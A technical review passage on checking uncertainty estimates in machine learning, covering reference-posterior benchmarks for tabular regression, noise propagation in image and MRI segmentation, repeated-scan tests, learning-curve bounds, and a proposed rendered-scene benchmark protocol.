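Checking an estimate requires a reference that no network produced. To create one, Wizgall and colleagues keep the inputs of a real tabular dataset, draw a function at random from a known family, generate new outputs from it, and add noise of known size. Because they know how they drew the function, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each possible function is given the training data. This distribution, which they call the reference posterior, depends on the data and how the experimenters generated them, but not on the method under test.

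The posterior risk of a prediction is its expected loss over all these functions and over the noise. For squared error,

posterior risk = noise variance + variance of the plausible functions + (prediction − mean of the plausible functions)².

The first term, the Bayes error, is the aleatoric part, and it would remain even if the true function were known. The second term reflects the limited training data. The third, which Wizgall and colleagues call the deployment gap, appears when a network is too simple, badly trained or based on wrong assumptions. Suppose the plausible functions give 4 and 6 with equal probability, the noise variance is 2 and the network predicts 7. The posterior risk is 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, of which 5 is epistemic. If all the members of an ensemble predicted about 7, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero.

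They built 312 tasks from 13 tables, three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two patterns of training coverage. Across 17 methods, the aleatoric estimates had rank correlations with the true uncertainty of 0.42 to 0.86, and the epistemic estimates had correlations of 0.16 to 0.69. The two best methods for both parts use Gaussian processes, which become less certain as an input moves away from the training data. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of the plausible functions more closely than it followed the whole epistemic part, so the methods largely missed the deployment gap.

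Some of the correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty was real. The true noise and the true spread of plausible functions had an average correlation of 0.42, while the two estimates from an ordinary ensemble had one of 0.36. One tree-based method produced estimates with a correlation of 1.00, which the data cannot explain.

Another test trained methods on white wine and checked whether they assigned higher epistemic uncertainty to red wine. Three methods based on Gaussian processes separated the two almost perfectly, with AUROCs of about 0.98. When the researchers compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, those three methods fell to between 0.53 and 0.57, and an ensemble scored highest, at 0.67. The ranking therefore depends on the kind of unfamiliarity, so this popular test is a poor substitute for checking against a known answer.

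Like the correlations in the Berlin benchmark, these rank correlations do not measure the amount of uncertainty. The study also covers only regression on tabular data. Extending it to images would require a probability distribution over functions that turn photographs into masks, and a way to sample from all those that fit the training set. Wizgall and colleagues kept the neural networks in their function families small because exact inference takes so much computation. *PosteriorBench* (2026), which tests programs that reconstruct physical quantities from partial measurements, likewise lists the computation needed for accurate reference distributions as a limit on its size.

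Isolating the aleatoric part requires knowing only how scenes, labels and noise arise, not which functions are still plausible given the training data. An experimenter who writes the program that generates all three knows everything that p(label | image) depends on, though calculating it can still be hard. Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025) describe a case where the calculation is manageable in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*. They generate artificial signals with random jumps, blur them, hide parts or add noise, and use an established sampling algorithm to draw possible original signals with the correct probabilities given the degraded one. Each jump resembles a border between two regions, so adding labels would turn this into a small segmentation problem with a known answer.

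### From the noisy image back to the clean one

A clean-trained network becomes useful again if a program first works out which clean images could lie behind the noisy one. The program draws many images from p(clean image | noisy image), the network segments each of them, and the average output at a pixel estimates the probability of the label. The noisy image and the network stay fixed. The entropy split then applies with clean images in place of models:

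entropy of the average = average entropy + mutual information between label and clean image.

If the network gives a pixel a building probability of 1 in three of four clean images and 0 in the fourth, the average is 0.75, and all 0.81 bits of uncertainty come from the noise. If it gives 0.5 in all four, as it should for a carport, all 1 bit of uncertainty would remain in a noiseless photograph. Both terms are aleatoric here, so mutual information doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty as it does for an ensemble.

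The answer depends heavily on the prior, the assumed probability of each clean image. Suppose again that roofs have a brightness of 0.6, pavement has 0.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the prior treats every pixel separately, the best guess is wrong for 31% of pixels. If, with the same sensor, the prior restricts the border to a straight wall 40 pixels long in one of two positions a pixel apart, all 40 readings count towards the same decision, and the best guess is wrong in only 0.08% of images. For the same reason, a program trained only on healthy knees may remove a small lesion from every clean image it draws, and the segmentations will then match each other but all miss the lesion.

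Prakash, Krull and Jug (2020), in *Fully Unsupervised Diversity Denoising with Convolutional Variational Autoencoders*, built such a program for microscope images. Their network, DivNoising, trains on noisy images alone. It turns a noisy image into a distribution over hidden numbers and decodes each draw into a clean image. The penalty uses a noise model to calculate how probable the recorded image would be if the decoded image were the true one. Prakash and colleagues describe the remaining variation as aleatoric uncertainty. They say the method works less well on ordinary photographs, which are too varied for their small networks to learn.

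The DivNoising paper segmented cells in fly wings with a fixed program based on brightness thresholds. Combining the segmentations of several DivNoising samples gave a better result than segmenting the original low-noise images. In *Interpretable Unsupervised Diversity Denoising and Artefact Removal* (2021), an improved version of DivNoising needed only three samples to achieve this. The low-noise images contain more information than the noisy ones from which the samples were generated, so combining the segmentations probably corrected mistakes made by the thresholding program. The differences between the sampled segmentations would then reflect both the program's instability and the effect of the noise.

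Most research on carrying uncertainty from an image into its segmentation concerns fast MRI. A scanner saves time by measuring only part of k-space, and many images then fit the same measurements. The uncertainty comes from missing data rather than noise, but the reasoning is the same. Fischer, Küstner and Baumgartner (2023) were the first to try it, in *Uncertainty Estimation and Propagation in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*. Their network, PHiRec, draws 20 possible knee images per scan, and a U-Net trained on complete scans segments each one. They compared it with dropout, an ensemble of 20 networks and other methods at 4, 8 and 16 times the normal speed. PHiRec's uncertainty maps matched the actual errors best, both in the images and in the segmentations. It was also the only method whose image uncertainty rose consistently as the scans became faster. For most of the others, image uncertainty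 fell when the speed rose from 4 to 8 times normal, although the scanner had recorded less. However, PHiRec does not force its images to agree with the data that the scanner did record.

Morshuis, Hein and Baumgartner (2024), in *Segmentation-guided MRI reconstruction for meaningfully diverse reconstructions*, used a diffusion model to enforce that agreement and found another problem. They drew 16 images per slice and compared the largest and smallest segmentations. Then they steered the model towards images that gave as large or as small a segmentation as possible. The table shows the difference between the largest and smallest segmentations as a share of the largest.

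| Scan speed | Repeated sampling | Steered sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4× | 0.045 | 0.126 |
| 8× | 0.075 | 0.322 |
| 12× | 0.096 | 0.473 |
| 16× | 0.113 | 0.586 |

At 16 times the normal speed, 4.9% of the smallest sampled segmentation lay outside the correct one, compared with 2.0% of the smallest steered one. Morshuis and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling understates the uncertainty. But the steered values aren't probabilities, and some of the range may come from images that exploit weaknesses of the segmentation network. The researchers say it is unclear which range is the right size.

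Fischer, Morshuis and colleagues (2025) tested the spread directly in *CUTE-MRI*. They used PHiRec to measure cartilage volume in knees and the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, and stopped each simulated scan once the results varied little enough. If the errors are Gaussian, an interval of one standard deviation either side of the estimate should contain the correct value about 68% of the time, but it did so in only 17.6% of the knee cases and 20.0% of the heart cases. Widening the intervals by a factor taken from other patients raised this to 61.1% and 85.7%, short of the 90% target. Fischer and colleagues suspect that those patients differed from the test patients. For the heart, the factor came from only five patients, and the largest error among five can guarantee coverage of only five cases in six. Stopping when an interval looks narrow also favours scans whose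 intervals are too narrow. The errors include those of the segmentation network, so the test doesn't measure the aleatoric part alone.

Even with a good prior, the sampling program can get the spread wrong. Many diffusion samplers approximate how well a half-finished image fits the measurements. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) show in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* that this approximation can give the possible images the wrong relative weights or produce images that the measurements rule out. This can happen even with simple Gaussian noise and only one correct type of answer, as long as the prior contains several types of image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a check for real data that compares the samples with the distribution implied by the noise model and the learned prior. Such a check can detect errors in the sampler but not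 in the prior.

A network can also sample segmentations directly from the incomplete measurements, without first producing a clean image. The method in *Information-Theoretic Optimization for Task-Adapted Compressed Sensing Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2026) does this, and its samples vary more when the scanner takes fewer measurements. This removes the separate sampler, but as in the first design, the results depend entirely on what the network learned from its training pairs.

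### Repeating the measurement

An experimenter who can record the same scene many times can use real noise instead of simulating it. The scene and the network stay fixed, so the outputs vary only because of the measurement. Unlike a simulation, this design makes no assumption about the noise, but the result still describes how one particular network responds to it.

A segmentation method can be consistent without being correct. *AssemblyNet* (2019) compares methods for segmenting brain scans on four people who were scanned twice. The automatic methods agreed with themselves at a Dice score above 90%, while an expert reached 76.8%. The expert's inconsistency is a reason to trust the labels less. The networks may only have made the same mistakes twice, so their consistency doesn't show that the scans left little doubt about the borders.

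The scene also has to stay the same, which is difficult with patients. *Accurate and robust segmentation of neuroanatomy in T1-weighted MRI* (2019) uses pairs of scans taken up to 90 days apart and notes that aligning them and interpolating between voxels add errors. Shaw and colleagues tried to align repeat scans with and without faults, but the alignment was too imprecise and affected the uncertainty. Small structures are affected most. Kondrateva, Barg and Vasiliev (2025), in *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time*, found volume differences of up to 7–8% in regions such as the amygdala, even under controlled conditions.

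Repeated scans are more useful for testing an uncertainty estimate obtained by another method. In *Confidence Matters*, Wickremasinghe, Gibogwe and colleagues (2026) used two groups of healthy volunteers, one of 92 and one of 20, who each had two heart scans on one day. For each scan, they calculated separate 95% intervals from five networks, ten runs with dropout and ten altered copies of the images. They checked whether the interval from one scan contained the average result from the other. For the pumping measure in the larger group, the interval contained that average in 28–32% of cases with the five networks, 27–34% with altered copies and only 7–8% with dropout.

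If both scans have independent errors of the same size, even a perfect 95% interval from one scan would contain the other scan's result only about 83% of the time. The actual figures are far lower. Wickremasinghe and colleagues attribute most of the variation to repositioning the patient and planning the scan again, so we can learn little about sensor noise from the experiment.

Taking repeated exposures of a fixed scene with a camera on a tripod avoids these problems. Prakash and colleagues average repeated microscope exposures to approximate the clean image, then measure how single exposures vary around it. On one set of plant images, the variance increased linearly with brightness, as expected for shot noise. Repeated exposures therefore provide a measured noise model, which the first three designs need. They can also provide training data if annotators label the averaged image and the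 network trains on single exposures.

### Growing the training set

The last design needs neither a noise model nor a sampler. The experimenter fixes the population of images and trains the same kind of network on more and more of them. On new images, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label is

test loss = average H(label | image) + average KL(true probabilities ‖ network's probabilities).

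The first term is the average Bayes error in bits, and no network's expected loss can be lower. The second is never negative and should shrink as training improves. Every test loss is therefore an upper limit on the average aleatoric uncertainty, apart from chance variation in the test set. This holds even for a badly calibrated network, so it is the most dependable result these designs can give with real images.

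Finding the exact level requires extrapolation. If the loss is 0.60 bits with 1,000 images, 0.55 with 4,000 and 0.525 with 16,000, the improvement halves each time, and the loss will approach 0.50 if that pattern continues. It may not continue. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with simulated trees, four times as much data reduced one network's error in mass by only 3%, which could have been mistaken for a plateau, but the next fourfold increase reduced it by another 24%.

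A curve can also level off too high. Alamri and colleagues tested networks with one or two hidden units, which stayed too uncertain however much data they received. Repeating the experiment with wider networks can reveal this, because a lower plateau shows that the earlier one wasn't purely aleatoric. The method yields one average for a population, so it can't identify which pixels in a photograph are ambiguous.

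### A protocol for a rendered benchmark

The following protocol is a proposal based on these studies, not a published benchmark. It has a small version with exact answers and a large version with realistic images.

1. **Generate the scenes.** Write a program that draws buildings, trees and lighting from stated probabilities and takes the masks from the geometry under a written rule. Include ambiguity of known size, such as a porch under 30% of the trees that overhang a roof. Unlike a fixed set of city patches, the program can supply as many new scenes as the experiment needs.

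2. **Measure the noise.** Photograph a still scene many times with a real camera, average the exposures and fit the noise variance at each brightness. Add this noise to the raw brightness of the rendered images, before any colour processing or compression.

3. **Calculate exact answers for small scenes.** Allow 20 positions for a wall, 10 brightnesses each for roof and pavement, and a porch or none, which gives 4,000 possible scenes. For every noisy image, multiply each scene's probability by the probability that it would produce that image, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The total weight of the scenes in which a pixel is building is its exact label probability. No network takes part.

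4. **Train on noisy images with correct labels.** Tell the network the noise level. Use 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 scenes, at least two network widths and five random starts for each combination, and test on new scenes.

5. **Score every method in bits.** Compare each pixel's aleatoric estimate with the exact entropy, and report the size of the error as well as the correlation. The methods should include ensembles, learned noise, sampled clean images and input-noise simulation, which here becomes a candidate instead of the reference.

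6. **Change one cause at a time.** Raise the noise, alter the labelling rule, reduce the training set, or introduce unfamiliar buildings. After the first two changes, the exact answers show how much the aleatoric estimate should move. With fewer training scenes, it shouldn't move at all.

7. **Extend the test to full-size images.** Listing every scene is impossible here, so use the lowest test loss as an upper limit. An aleatoric estimate whose average lies clearly above it is wrong. Subtract the average entropy of the clean images, which the generator's ambiguity determines, to limit what the noise can have added.

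8. **Check the simulation against a camera.** Print some of the rendered scenes, photograph them repeatedly in dim light from a fixed position, and repeat the tests. The noise is then real and the masks are still known.

The small scenes could also provide a known epistemic part. Suppose the experimenter draws the share of trees with porches uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps it secret. If three of the ten trees in the training set have porches, the plausible shares have a known distribution with a mean of one third. For squared error, the Bayes error for the next tree is 0.205, and the spread of the plausible shares adds 0.017. If a network predicts a porch with probability 0.5, the deployment gap adds another 0.028, for a posterior risk of 0.250. With a thousand trees, the spread would almost vanish, but the gap would remain if the network still predicted 0.5.
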